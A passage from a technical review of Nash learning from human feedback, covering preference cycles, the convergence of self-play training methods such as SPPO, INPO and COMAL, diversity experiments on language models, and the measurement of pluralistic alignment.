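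It is unclear which shape high-quality answers would have. Many differences between ordinary answers come from errors, poor organization and missing information. Once a model has fixed these, its best answers may be nearly tied, with the clearest or most familiar slightly ahead. The top would then be narrow. But readers of two excellent stories may want different things, whereas chess players share a definition of winning. If the stories are equally good, readers could choose by taste, and their preferences might look more like Blotto.

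The judge data do not settle whether cycles are common among the best answers. Xu and colleagues found more cycles when models were close in strength, but models can be close in strength and still give answers far from the best possible one. Nearly all the summaries that Gupta and Kumar used were fluent, and fluency was among the criteria with the most cycles. This could be because cycles are common among the best answers, or because the judge guesses when summaries differ little.

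### Facts, taste and contested questions

When a prompt has a right answer, cycles among the top answers should be rare. Informed people prefer correct answers to wrong ones, so they are left choosing between different explanations of the same fact. Cycles that do appear may be mistakes. Chawla and colleagues found that one model's choices about city populations fit several rankings. Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, was third in rankings with a combined weight of 41% and 41st in the most common ranking. A mixture based on these preferences would add variety by sometimes giving wrong answers.

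Prompts about taste are better candidates for cycles, because there are many possible ideas and people's preferences differ. Small majorities are easy to reverse, so a few differences between groups could produce a cycle. But they also make real cycles hard to distinguish from noise, and a shared liking for the familiar can produce a Condorcet winner. Readers can also disagree sharply without creating a cycle. If 51% of people like one kind of joke best and agree on the order of the others, their favorite wins every contest.

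People can disagree about a question without their collective preferences forming a cycle. Suppose the possible answers to a political question lie on a line from left to right, and each person likes an answer less the further it is from their own position. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the median person's favorite answer is then a Condorcet winner, ties aside. NLHF would give only this answer, even if the population were deeply divided. When a question involves several independent issues, a Condorcet winner is no longer guaranteed and cycles become possible.

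Disagreement alone is weak evidence of cycles, because whether they form also depends on how many people hold each ranking. Chawla and colleagues fitted three rankings to human responses to the runaway-car dilemmas. The most common, which protects children and pregnant women, accounts for 59% of comparisons. Another, which protects doctors and executives instead, accounts for 26%. If everyone followed one of these rankings exactly, the most common one would decide every majority vote and there would be no cycle. Choices in the fitted model are partly random, so cycles remain possible.

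### Measuring how often no answer wins

None of these rates measures the share of open-ended prompts for which people's preferences have no Condorcet winner. A rate per triple can't determine that share, because a cycle rules out a Condorcet winner only when it is among the top answers. The GPT-4-Turbo figures cover a judge's choices among three answers, and the polls cover short lists that people wrote themselves.

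A direct test for cycles would start with a list of different ideas for each prompt, so that paraphrases are not counted as separate answers. Ten ideas make 45 pairs. With 1,001 judgments per pair, enough to identify majorities of 55% reliably, a single prompt would need about 45,000 judgments. The reward model for Reddit summaries described earlier used about 64,000 comparisons in total. A developer deciding whether to use NLHF would need such an experiment, although Liu and colleagues' theorems do not depend on it.

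Having about 1,000 people rank all ten ideas would be much cheaper, and would show whether majority preferences form cycles even when each person's preferences are consistent. It could not detect cycles within one person's choices, because a ranking rules them out. To find those, researchers would have to ask the same people to compare pairs, and repeat some of the questions to see which choices were stable.

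## Whether self-play training reaches the mixture

If people's preferences among the best answers to a prompt form a cycle, the NLHF equilibrium is a mixture. A language model can produce too many texts to list, so nobody can solve the game directly. Training has to approach the mixture by repeatedly updating the policy, but the simplest update rule moves the policy away from it.

### Multiplying by win rates

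Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, start from a rule known as multiplicative weights:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z

Here P(y ≻ π_t) is the chance that answer y beats an answer drawn from the current policy, η is the step size, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The rule makes frequently winning answers more likely. It is a discrete-time version of the replicator equation from ecology.

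Their training method, SPPO, approximates this rule with samples. In each round, the model generates K answers to a prompt, and a preference model compares every pair. An answer's estimated win rate is its average result against the K samples. The developer then trains the model so that log(π_{t+1} / π_t) for each sampled answer is close to η(win rate − 1/2). An answer that wins half the time should therefore keep its probability. The exact rule would subtract log Z instead of η/2, but estimating Z takes extra samples and comparisons.

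### Circling outward

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the policy gives rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. Against this policy, rock wins 50% of the time, paper 70% and scissors 30%. With η = 2, one exact update changes the shares to 58%, 29% and 13%. Further updates give these results:

| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average of all earlier policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
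| 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% | – |
| 5 | 9% | 74% | 17% | 43%, 45%, 12% |
| 10 | 9% | 5% | 86% | 24%, 44%, 31% |
| 15 | 90% | 2% | 8% | 30%, 30%, 40% |
| 20 | 35% | 65% | 0.2% | 43%, 27%, 30% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 9% | 91% | 31%, 42%, 27% |

The policy favors paper, then scissors, then rock, and each cycle brings it closer to giving a single answer. In the continuous version described earlier, the product of the three shares stays at 0.024. In the discrete version, every update uses win rates against the old policy, so the policy keeps raising paper's share slightly too long after rock has become scarce. The product falls with each step and is below 0.0005 after 20 steps. Smaller steps slow this drift but do not stop it. Close to the equilibrium, a step with η = 2 increases the distance from it by about 15%, and a step with η = 0.2 increases it by about 0.2%.

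The average policy approaches equal shares of the three options. The average share of scissors differs from one third by the total change in the log-odds of rock against paper, divided by three times the number of updates. Those log-odds swing more and more widely, but the swings grow more slowly than the number of updates. After 1,000 updates, each average share is within about 2 percentage points of one third, while the rarest option in the current policy has a share of less than one in a billion.

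Wu, Sun and colleagues prove a general version of this result. After T rounds, the average policy's distance from equilibrium is at most proportional to 1/√T, provided the step size is proportional to 1/√T and the network can represent every update exactly. This distance is the *duality gap*, which for a preference game without a penalty is twice the amount by which the best rival's win rate against the average policy exceeds one half.

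### The model that users get

A developer normally releases the last policy, not the average. Someone who used the model from update 10 would get scissors 86% of the time, even though the run satisfies the theorem. To release the average, the developer would have to keep every earlier version and pick one at random for each answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, object that storing and using all these versions takes too many resources. Munos and colleagues tried a less demanding approximation, Nash-EMA, which uses a moving average of the network's past parameters, but averaging parameters is not the same as averaging the probabilities of whole answers.

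Many learning rules of this kind drift away from mixtures. *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) cites a series of results showing that the only single policies that are stable and attract nearby policies are strict equilibria, where each player has one clearly best choice. In a preference game, that choice is a Condorcet winner, a response preferred to every other in pairwise comparisons. Ordinary self-play therefore settles most reliably when the equilibrium is a single response rather than a mixture.

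*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) shows that players can still learn some mixed equilibria if they smooth their responses and take small enough steps, though they settle near the equilibrium rather than exactly on it. A KL penalty smooths responses in a similar way.

*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on a cycle in which answer 2 beats answer 1 with probability 90%, answer 3 beats answer 2 with probability 90%, and answer 1 beats answer 3 with probability 80%. The equilibrium policy gives answers 1, 2 and 3 about 36%, 27% and 36% of the time. SPPO, starting from 20%, 50% and 30%, spiraled away from the equilibrium. Repeated rounds of DPO did worse. Each round settled almost entirely on one answer, and fresh comparisons then favored the answer that beats it, so the next round switched to that one.

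### Settling on a penalized equilibrium

Two of the remedies keep a permanent KL penalty toward the reference policy. In the first, Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, the current policy competes against a *geometric mixture* of itself and the reference policy, formed by multiplying powers of their probabilities and rescaling the result. If the current policy gives one answer 98% of the time and two others 1% each, while the reference policy gives each a third of the time, a mixture with a weight of one quarter on the reference policy gives the two rare answers about 3% each. This pull toward the reference policy stops the outward drift.

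Munos and colleagues prove that Nash-MD's last policy converges to the penalized equilibrium if every answer has its own adjustable probability. (A table in *COMAL* lists Nash-MD as not converging, but the paper's text is consistent with their proof.) A neural network can't adjust each answer's probability separately, and nobody can compute the geometric mixture over all possible texts. The practical version mixes the two policies one token at a time, which the theorem does not cover.

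The second remedy is INPO, from *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). It adds the penalty to the multiplicative-weights rule, samples only from the current policy, and avoids estimating win rates. The model generates two answers, a judge picks the better one, and the network fits a target for the log-odds between them. Because both answers come from the current policy, these targets average to the correct difference in win rates.

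The divergence between INPO's policy and the penalized equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as 1/T, where T is the number of rounds, if each update is exact and every answer's probability stays within a fixed factor of its reference probability. With τ = 0.1, the bound is at best 3,200/(T + 1), so guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 would take about 32,000 rounds. The experiments in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* ran for three rounds. INPO may converge much faster than its bound, but the theorem does not show that three rounds are enough.

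In the test cycle from *COMAL*, INPO settled, but not on the original equilibrium. With τ = 0.1, the penalized equilibrium for that starting policy is about 27.5%, 28% and 44.5%, and the best rival would beat it 53% of the time. *COMAL* counts this as a failure, since only the original equilibrium guarantees at least a 50% win rate against every policy. This hardly matters for diversity, because all three answers remain common, as they do in the running example with the same τ and a uniform reference policy. With a narrow reference policy, however, the penalty can keep the mixture on one answer.

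### Moving the reference policy

The other two remedies are meant to reach the original equilibrium by solving a series of penalized games. Each game's solution becomes the reference policy for the next, so the penalty no longer ties the model to its starting point.

Wang and colleagues' method, MPO, treats the reference policy as a magnet that attracts the current policy. They cite a theorem that, while the magnet is fixed, the divergence from the penalized equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 + ηα with each step, where η is the step size and α is the strength of attraction. The step size must be at most α/L², where L measures how sharply the payoffs respond to a change in policy. With α = 0.1 and L = 1, the largest allowed step removes about 1% of the divergence, so halving it takes about 70 steps. If training solves each penalized game almost exactly before moving the magnet, the policies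 converge to the equilibrium of the original game, which has no penalty.

The practical version of MPO weakens this argument. To save memory it keeps only one extra model, which serves as both magnet and opponent until the next replacement. Against a fixed opponent, the best penalized policy is

π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π_ref) / α) / Z

This is exactly one multiplicative-weights update with step size 1/α. Fully solving each round would therefore bring back the outward circling. Wang and colleagues ran three rounds on one model and four on another. They reported safety scores, win rates and benchmark results, none of which would reveal circling.

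COMAL, the method from Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, updates the opponent along with the policy. Each penalized game then has the solution

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π_{t+1}) / τ) / Z

COMAL differs from multiplicative weights only in using win rates against the new policy instead of the old one. This makes the policy spiral inward instead of outward. From 60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors, a COMAL step with τ = 0.5 gives about 54%, 30% and 16%. The product of the shares rises from 0.024 to 0.026, while a multiplicative-weights step of the same size lowers it to 0.022. Close to the equilibrium, each COMAL step removes about 13% of the remaining distance. The new policy appears on both sides of the equation, so finding it takes an inner loop of training. In the test cycle, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues used 200 outer steps with 25 inner steps each, and COMAL was the only method to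 reach the equilibrium.

The COMAL paper proves that the algorithm's last policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game even if each regularized game is solved only approximately, as long as the errors shrink fast enough. The proof assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every answer the starting model can give. The paper calls this assumption mild, but it is very strong for a language model. The starting model gives some probability to almost any string of words, so the equilibrium would have to include nonsense. The assumption also fails whenever there is a Condorcet winner. COMAL may well converge without it, but the theorem does not cover that case.

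| Method | Where the last policy converges | What the proof requires |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO | No guarantee; the average approaches the original equilibrium | Exact updates and a small step size for long runs |
| Nash-MD | Penalized equilibrium | A separate adjustable probability for every answer |
| INPO | Penalized equilibrium | Exact updates and limited movement away from the reference policy |
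| MPO | Original equilibrium | A nearly exact solution of each penalized game |
| COMAL | Original equilibrium | An equilibrium that includes every possible answer, and errors that shrink quickly |

### Tests on language models

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues also trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. COMAL's models beat models trained with every other method they tested, with win rates of at least 60% in one set of experiments and 56% in the other. But these experiments could not show whether COMAL finds a mixture, because the preferences contained no cycles.

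The preference function was an equal-weight average of two Bradley–Terry models with rewards r₁ and r₂. The average for y over y′ is above 50% exactly when

r₁(y) + r₂(y) > r₁(y′) + r₂(y′)

With equal weights, the sum of the two rewards therefore ranks all the answers in a single order, so the original equilibrium is always a single answer, apart from ties. Unequal weights can produce a cycle, and an appendix to *COMAL* gives an example with weights of 60% and 40%. A smaller experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model used a pairwise preference model, which could contain cycles, but it tracked only win rates and answer length.

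High win rates against a few other models are also weak evidence of an equilibrium, because no policy should be able to beat an equilibrium policy. A direct test would be to train a new opponent to beat the finished model.

### What the proofs leave out

The theorems assume that every update includes every answer, but training can directly reinforce only the answers it samples. After 20 updates in the rock-paper-scissors example, scissors has a share of 0.2%. The exact rule would multiply that share by about 1.2 at the next update and eventually make scissors dominant. With five samples per prompt, though, scissors would be missing 99% of the time. Without scissors in the samples, paper would beat rock and lose to nothing, so training would raise paper's share again. The policy would then stop cycling and stay on one answer.

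Training also samples each prompt only a few times. In the larger *COMAL* experiments, a full run covered the prompts three times and drew five answers each time, so the model learned from 15 answers per prompt. In *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, each of the three rounds used new prompts. The proofs treat each prompt separately, but so few answers aren't enough to estimate a separate mixture for each one, so the network has to generalize across prompts.

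Shared parameters make this generalization possible, but an update for one prompt also changes the answers to others. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues acknowledge that neural network training is not guaranteed to find the required updates. If circling does occur, different prompts could be at different points in the cycle. The model might then look varied across prompts while giving nearly the same answer each time to any one prompt.

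The step sizes used in practice are far larger than the theory allows. COMAL's inner loop is guaranteed to converge for step sizes up to τ/(τ² + ½). In the first part of training, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues used η = 500 with τ of about 0.0007, which puts the limit at about 0.0013. An exact update with η = 500 would multiply the odds between two answers by about 150 for each percentage point difference in their win rates. A single pass over the data with a low learning rate probably moves the network much less than that, but the theorem does not establish where the network ends up.

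Finally, training finds the equilibrium of the preference model, which can differ from the equilibrium of people's preferences. In the running example, a preference model that underestimated C's share against A by six points would remove the mixture, even if the training method worked perfectly.

### Solving the game at answering time

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) introduces Best-of-Nash, a method that needs no training. It draws N answers from an existing model and uses a preference model to compare every pair. Linear programming then finds the exact equilibrium of this small game, and the user receives one answer drawn from the resulting mixture. Because no policy is trained, there is no last policy that could fail to reach the mixture, and the method works with commercial models whose parameters are secret.

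The existing model only has to give the rare answers often enough for them to appear in the sample. Suppose it gives A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each, with the preferences of the running example. Best-of-Nash with 16 sampled answers and a perfect preference model gives A 61% of the time, B 4% and C 34%, compared with 57%, 14% and 29% at the full equilibrium. B remains rare because it is missing from 44% of the sets of 16. When a set contains C but not B, C gets all the probability because it beats A.

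Hosseini and colleagues prove that the duality gap is at most

3 · ε · C

where ε is the typical (root-mean-square) error of the preference model on pairs of the existing model's answers, and C is the *coverage*. The number of samples must be at least 4 · log(2/ε) · C. Coverage compares the existing model with whichever policy is hardest to reach from it. It works out to 1 divided by the probability of the rarest answer the model can give. If that answer has a probability of 10% and the preference model's error is half a percentage point, the gap is at most 0.15, so no rival wins more than 57.5% of the time. This guarantee requires 240 samples and nearly 29,000 comparisons for one prompt.

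If each distinct text counts as a separate answer, the rarest one is so improbable that the bound is above 1, which is useless because the gap can never exceed 1. The bound is informative only when there are few possible answers, such as a few ideas, each grouped with its paraphrases. Hosseini and colleagues also construct cases in which the gap must be at least proportional to ε · C, so no method that relies on the same model and preference data can guarantee a much smaller gap in general.

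A faster version, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces linear programming with a variant of multiplicative weights and returns the average of the policies from all its steps. Averaging a series of large networks is impractical, but it is easy here because each step's policy is a list of N probabilities. The gap is at most 5 · ε · C. On summaries of Reddit posts, both versions matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model.

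When preferences have no cycle, Best-of-Nash, like NLHF, does not create variety, and a larger sample makes repeated requests more likely to return the same answer.

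## Training experiments that measured diversity

Researchers usually judge preference-game training by win rates, which can rise whether a model's answers become more varied or less. A few experiments also give some indication of variety, but none trains a language model on known cyclic preferences while changing only the objective.

### Self-play with and without a penalty

*RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) trained the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds, each on a different third of about 60,000 prompts. The model gave five answers to each prompt, and PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compared them. One version used SPPO, the multiplicative-weights method from the previous section, which has no penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Other versions added a penalty to the same loss.

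To measure diversity, the team sampled 16 answers to each prompt in the AlpacaEval benchmark and computed Self-BLEU on the first 200 tokens of each answer. A higher score means the answers share more wording. The win rates below are against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length.

| Penalty | Self-BLEU, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Win rate, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 0.751 | 0.754 | 0.758 | 28.5% |
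| KL(π ‖ π_ref), the usual penalty | 0.747 | 0.730 | 0.691 | 34.2% |
| KL in both directions | 0.747 | 0.743 | 0.714 | 35.4% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.745 | 0.740 | 0.739 | 30.0% |

Without a penalty, the answers became slightly more repetitive, though a change of 0.007 could be noise. With the usual KL penalty (which the paper calls "reverse KL"), they became more varied and won more often.

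All four versions play a preference game with the same judge and prompts, so the extra variety comes from the penalty. If cycles in PairRM's preferences were keeping answers varied, this should show most clearly in the version without a penalty, which has nothing else to spread its answers out. That version was the least varied. This is only weak evidence against the idea that cycles preserve diversity, because SPPO's last policy may be far from the equilibrium and the team did not check whether PairRM's preferences were cyclic on these prompts.

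The experiment also does not compare the equilibrium with reward maximization. The paper gives no Self-BLEU score for a reward-trained model or for Mistral before training, so a score of 0.691 could mean that training added variety or only that it removed less.

Tang and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty helps because a reference policy trained on diverse data gives several kinds of answer high probability, and the penalty pulls the trained policy back toward all of them. But the KL penalty in RLHF does the same.

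An example in the paper's appendix shows the penalty's effect. The possible answers are points on a plane, many of them equally good, and the reference policy is uniform. SPPO ended up choosing a single point, while a version with a penalty spread its choices over the good region. This example involves ties rather than cycles. When several answers tie for best, any mixture of them is an equilibrium, including a policy that always gives the same one. The diversity therefore comes from the penalty, as it does in RLHF when answers have equal rewards.

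### Cycles among three options

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested self-play on a preference cycle they had built. They asked Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, to name its favorite color from red, blue and green. The prompt stopped just before the color, so the model had to supply only one word. The 2,048 training comparisons came from a simulated population whose preferences formed a symmetric cycle. After self-play training, the model gave each color about a third of the time, while the RLHF model always gave green. When the population had a majority winner, the self-play model gave that color nearly every time. These results agree with the theory.

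The two training runs differed in more than the objective. The self-play run had an entropy bonus, while the RLHF run had none. Random colors also made up 10% of each self-play batch, so no color could disappear from training, and the self-play run lasted 30 epochs instead of 4. In a symmetric cycle, the equilibrium produces every color equally often, and an entropy bonus alone favors the same result. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the game from the effect of the bonus.

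A lopsided cycle avoids this problem because its equilibrium has unequal shares. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) simulated three groups of raters with consistent rankings and varied the groups' sizes. Self-play came very close to the exact equilibrium across these cases. A policy trained on a reward model typically settled on one option, even though the reward model kept learning from new comparisons. The two methods differed only in how they scored each choice, with the same learning algorithm and network sizes. This is the cleanest evidence that replacing the reward with a game can prevent collapse, but the experiment involved three options and no language model.

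A second experiment shows how the mixture can fail to reach users. Swamy and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a point on a plane. Each finishing point lost to points up to 45 degrees further around the circle, and within each slice of the circle, points farther from the center won. By symmetry, the equilibrium spreads the robot's finishing points evenly around the circle. During training, the robot covered the whole circle by sweeping around it continuously, so anyone who stopped training at a given moment would probably have a robot that favored one direction. The practical version of the algorithm returns the single policy that performs best on validation data, rather than averaging the policies from training.

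### Reward and game on the same language model

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* contains the closest comparison of RLHF and NLHF on ordinary prompts. Its experiments start from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and use HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A separate reward model learned each attribute, and lower complexity and verbosity counted as better. The preference function sets an answer's win rate over another to the share of the five attributes on which it scores higher, so an answer that scores higher on three has a win rate of 60%.

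The RLHF model maximized the average of the five rewards, and the NLHF model used Nash-MD. Both trained for 1,000 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.001, which gave the best results for each method in a search over settings. A third model was trained on the paper's own Stackelberg game, in which a second answer is meant to improve on the first.

The most informative test draws several answers from a trained model and the same number from the original model. For each attribute, it compares the highest-scoring answer from each set. The table gives the trained model's win rate, averaged over the five attributes.

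| Answers drawn from each model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 59.4% | 46.4% | 40.3% | 36.6% | 33.8% |
| NLHF | 72.6% | 71.8% | 72.0% | 71.9% | 71.8% |
| Stackelberg | 73.8% | 77.3% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 76.5% |

A model that always gives the same answer gains nothing from extra attempts, while the original model keeps improving. The RLHF model had collapsed to a stock apology for being unable to discuss political topics, and its win rate on helpfulness fell from 32% with one answer to under 4% with five. The NLHF model's win rate stayed steady, which suggests that it gained about as much from extra attempts as the original model did. This is indirect evidence of variety, since the test does not count distinct answers.

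Cycles probably don't explain the difference. The two methods have the same KL coefficient but different payoff scales, so the penalty restrains NLHF more. They also combine the five attributes differently. The reward is an average, so a short refusal's high scores for low complexity and low verbosity can outweigh its poor scores on everything else. The preference function gives each attribute one vote, so a refusal that wins on those two attributes but loses on helpfulness, correctness and coherence gets only 40% of the vote. Majority voting can therefore rule out the refusal even without a cycle.

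The researchers compared 20 answers to each validation prompt, five from each of four models, and found at least one preference cycle for 57% of prompts. But five unrelated rankings of 20 answers would almost always produce a cycle somewhere, and the equilibrium depends only on cycles among the best answers. The voters are also attributes of quality, so a mixture caused by these cycles would not represent different groups of people.

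The Stackelberg model's advantage comes from seeing its previous answer. In a symmetric three-answer cycle, the ideal second player always replies with the answer that beats the previous one. A user therefore sees their favorite within two attempts 67% of the time and within three attempts every time, compared with 56% and 70% for independent samples from the NLHF equilibrium. A chat model repeatedly asked for a different answer also uses its previous answers.

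One run with a larger model (1.5 billion parameters) shows why the choice of diversity measure matters. With one setting of the Stackelberg method, the model answered every prompt with a short request for more information. Its samples differed from one another but all said much the same thing.

### Experiments that report only quality

Munos and colleagues base their claim about diversity on a worked example with three types of people, so it is a prediction about training rather than an experimental result. Several later methods come with experiments, but these, including the tests of COMAL and MPO in the previous section, measure the quality of the outputs rather than their diversity.

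In multiplayer Nash preference optimization, each policy competes against a population of opponents. Wu and colleagues say this gives "improved coverage of diverse preference structures", but the only evidence in their abstract is results on instruction-following benchmarks. Covering diverse preferences could mean finding one answer that most raters accept, which would make outputs less varied.

An extension of the method gives players different judges, such as ones for helpfulness, safety and conciseness. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this game lacks the symmetry needed for a formal guarantee of equilibrium. The resulting policies might be diverse as a group even if each one rarely varied its own answer.

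*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applied a preference game to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. On one set of test prompts, the image generator SDXL trained with this method beat the original SDXL in 77.7% of comparisons, compared with 74.2% for SDXL trained with an online version of DPO. The main results are win rates and automatic scores for image quality and agreement with the prompt. They do not include a measure of how much the images for a prompt differ.

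Hu and colleagues' training data could hardly have tested the effect of cyclic preferences. For each prompt, they generated eight images, ranked them with five scoring models, and averaged the ranks. The images with the best and worst averages became the preferred and rejected examples, respectively. Because each image has a single average rank, the preferences within a batch cannot form a cycle, even if majority votes among the five models would.

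### Self-play for reasoning

Some researchers use "self-play" for a different kind of training, in which a model invents problems and then solves them. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, studied one such system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, with Qwen coding models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Entropy fell during training in both models, but it stayed higher in a 3-billion-parameter version that was not trained to set problems, perhaps because this reduced the total training pressure on it.

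The trained models solved more problems than the original models when each had a few attempts. With many attempts, the original models did better, though the difference was not statistically significant. So training seems to have made successful answers more likely without adding new kinds of solution, and it may have made some rare solutions harder to find.

These results are weak evidence about NLHF because the objectives are so different. The Absolute Zero Reasoner rewards the solver for answers that pass an automatic check and the problem-setter for the quality of its problems. It does not compare solutions with each other, so a correct solution earns no extra reward for being rare or for beating a common alternative, and the objective does not favor a mixture of solutions. The results still show that training a model on problems it generated itself is not enough to preserve diversity.

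### Training for diversity directly

Other methods reward variety without assuming anything about cycles. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes which answers go into the training pairs. The method samples a pool of answers to each prompt and scores their quality. It then uses a rare answer with a high score as the preferred example and a common answer with a low score as the rejected one. Compared with standard training, this increased diversity by 45.6% for the attributes of invented people and by 74.6% for stories, with similar win rates. The developer sets the quality threshold, and lowering it admits more unusual answers but also weaker ones.

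Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, split the KL penalty into two parts. KL divergence equals the cross-entropy between the policy and the reference policy, minus the policy's own entropy. The cross-entropy part discourages answers that are improbable under the reference policy, while the entropy part rewards variety. Standard training gives both parts the weight τ. If cross-entropy has the weight β and entropy has the weight α, the optimal policy is proportional to

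π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

In the earlier example, where the reference policy outputs A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each, setting both weights to 0.1 gives A 90%, B 10% and C less than 1%. Raising only α to 0.2 gives about 72%, 24% and 4%, so C gains as well as B, even though C has the lowest reward. Slocum and colleagues found that their models' answers varied more in wording and meaning, and that the models did better on hard problems when given many attempts. The trade-off between quality and diversity was also better than with a higher sampling temperature.

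These results are more useful than those for preference games to a developer who only wants more varied output, because they measure the gain in diversity and compare it with ordinary preference training. Along with the MARA method described earlier, they also set a baseline for NLHF to beat.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A decisive experiment would start with prompts for which the experimenter already knows people's preferences, which could come from the survey proposed earlier, in which about 1,000 people rank ten ideas per prompt. On some prompts, no idea would beat all the others. On the rest, one idea would, but by majorities similar in size to those on the first group. The sizes need to match because penalized training makes a model spread its answers more evenly when preferences are close, with or without a cycle.

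The experimenter would then train three copies of one model on the same comparisons, with the same optimizer and sampling settings. The first would use NLHF, which scores each answer by its win rate against the current policy. The second would score each answer by its win rate against the fixed reference policy, which *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* says an existing method, IPO, already optimizes. Both scores come from the same preference function and lie between 0 and 1, so the payoff scales match. But a score against a fixed opponent does not change as an answer becomes more common, so the second copy cannot benefit from a cycle. The third would use ordinary RLHF, to show what a developer gains in practice.

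The strength of the penalty would decide whether the effect is visible. In the running example, with a uniform reference policy, the exact solutions for A, B and C are:

| KL coefficient τ | Fixed opponent | NLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37%, 44%, 19% | 44%, 34%, 22% |
| 0.01 | 16%, 84%, under 0.1% | 58%, 17%, 25% |

The two policies are about equally varied at τ = 0.1, but the difference is large at τ = 0.01. Experiments should test a range of coefficients, because one that used only τ = 0.1 could miss a real cycle.

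The models should also be compared at equal KL divergence from the reference policy, because a model that has moved less has usually lost less variety. But this control can hide the effect it is meant to isolate. If the reference policy gives three answers equally often, the divergence is log 3 minus the policy's entropy, so two policies with the same divergence must have the same entropy. For example, RLHF with τ = 0.22 gives A 38%, B 51% and C 11%. This policy has the same divergence as the unpenalized NLHF equilibrium, so both have an effective number of 2.6 answers.

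The RLHF policy and the equilibrium differ in which answers they favor and which opponents they can beat. A rival that always gives A beats this RLHF policy 54.5% of the time, while no rival beats the equilibrium more than half the time. But against the uniform reference policy, RLHF wins 51.8% of the time and the equilibrium wins exactly 50%. A fair report would include both kinds of win rate, because each favors a different method.

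To measure diversity, the experimenter could draw at least 100 answers per prompt, group them by idea and calculate the effective number of ideas. Taking this measurement at several points in training would show whether the policy was still circling, and repeating each run would show how much of the variation was chance. If cycles are responsible for NLHF's advantage over the fixed-opponent copy, that advantage should be larger on prompts with no winning idea than on prompts with one. An equal advantage would suggest another cause.

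A much smaller first step would be to repeat the color experiment with a lopsided cycle, using the same entropy bonus and random samples in both runs. The twenty simulated people described at the start would be enough. With a weak bonus, reward maximization should make B the most common answer, and NLHF should make it the least common.

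## What pluralism in answers requires

Even if an experiment showed that cycles make NLHF's answers more varied, developers would still have to decide what the variety is for. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims that are all called pluralism, and the NLHF equilibrium meets none of them reliably.

### Three aims

*Overton pluralism* requires a single answer to set out every reasonable view. It is named after the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. *Steerable pluralism* requires a model to reason faithfully from whatever view or value the user specifies. *Distributional pluralism* requires a model to give each answer as often as a particular population would.

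Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate three kinds of pluralism with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions, and 20% want no change. An Overton-pluralistic model describes all three positions in every reply. A steerable model, told to put people with limited mobility first, works out what follows from that priority. A distributional model argues for the three positions in 50%, 30% and 20% of its replies.

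These aims can conflict. The Overton model might give nearly the same reply every time and so score badly on measures of diversity across repeated samples. The distributional model would score well, but each of its replies leaves out two of the three positions. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* describes the longer, more complete answers of trained models as a move from the distributional aim toward the Overton one.

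### Measuring each aim

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured Overton pluralism by asking 1,208 Americans how well eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their views. It grouped participants by opinion and calculated the share of groups that rated an answer above a threshold. The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1, so a typical answer left most groups unrepresented.

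*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* uses replies from online discussions as its reference. It breaks them into separate claims and checks how many a model's answer covers. Models covered fewer views once the user had revealed a belief. A user can therefore steer a model without asking it to, which reduces Overton pluralism.

Measuring coverage alone rewards a model for listing as many views as possible. Wu and Bodhwani recommend also measuring validity, the share of the views it lists that people hold. If people hold five views and a model lists ten, including four of the five, its coverage is 80% but its validity is 40%.

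Wu and Bodhwani measure steering by comparing how far the model's answers are from a group's real answers before and after the model is instructed to answer as that group would. Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy, and the model supports it 50% of the time by default and 95% of the time when steered. The instruction changed the model's answers a lot, but the error grew from 10 percentage points to 35 because the model gave a stereotype of the group's views.

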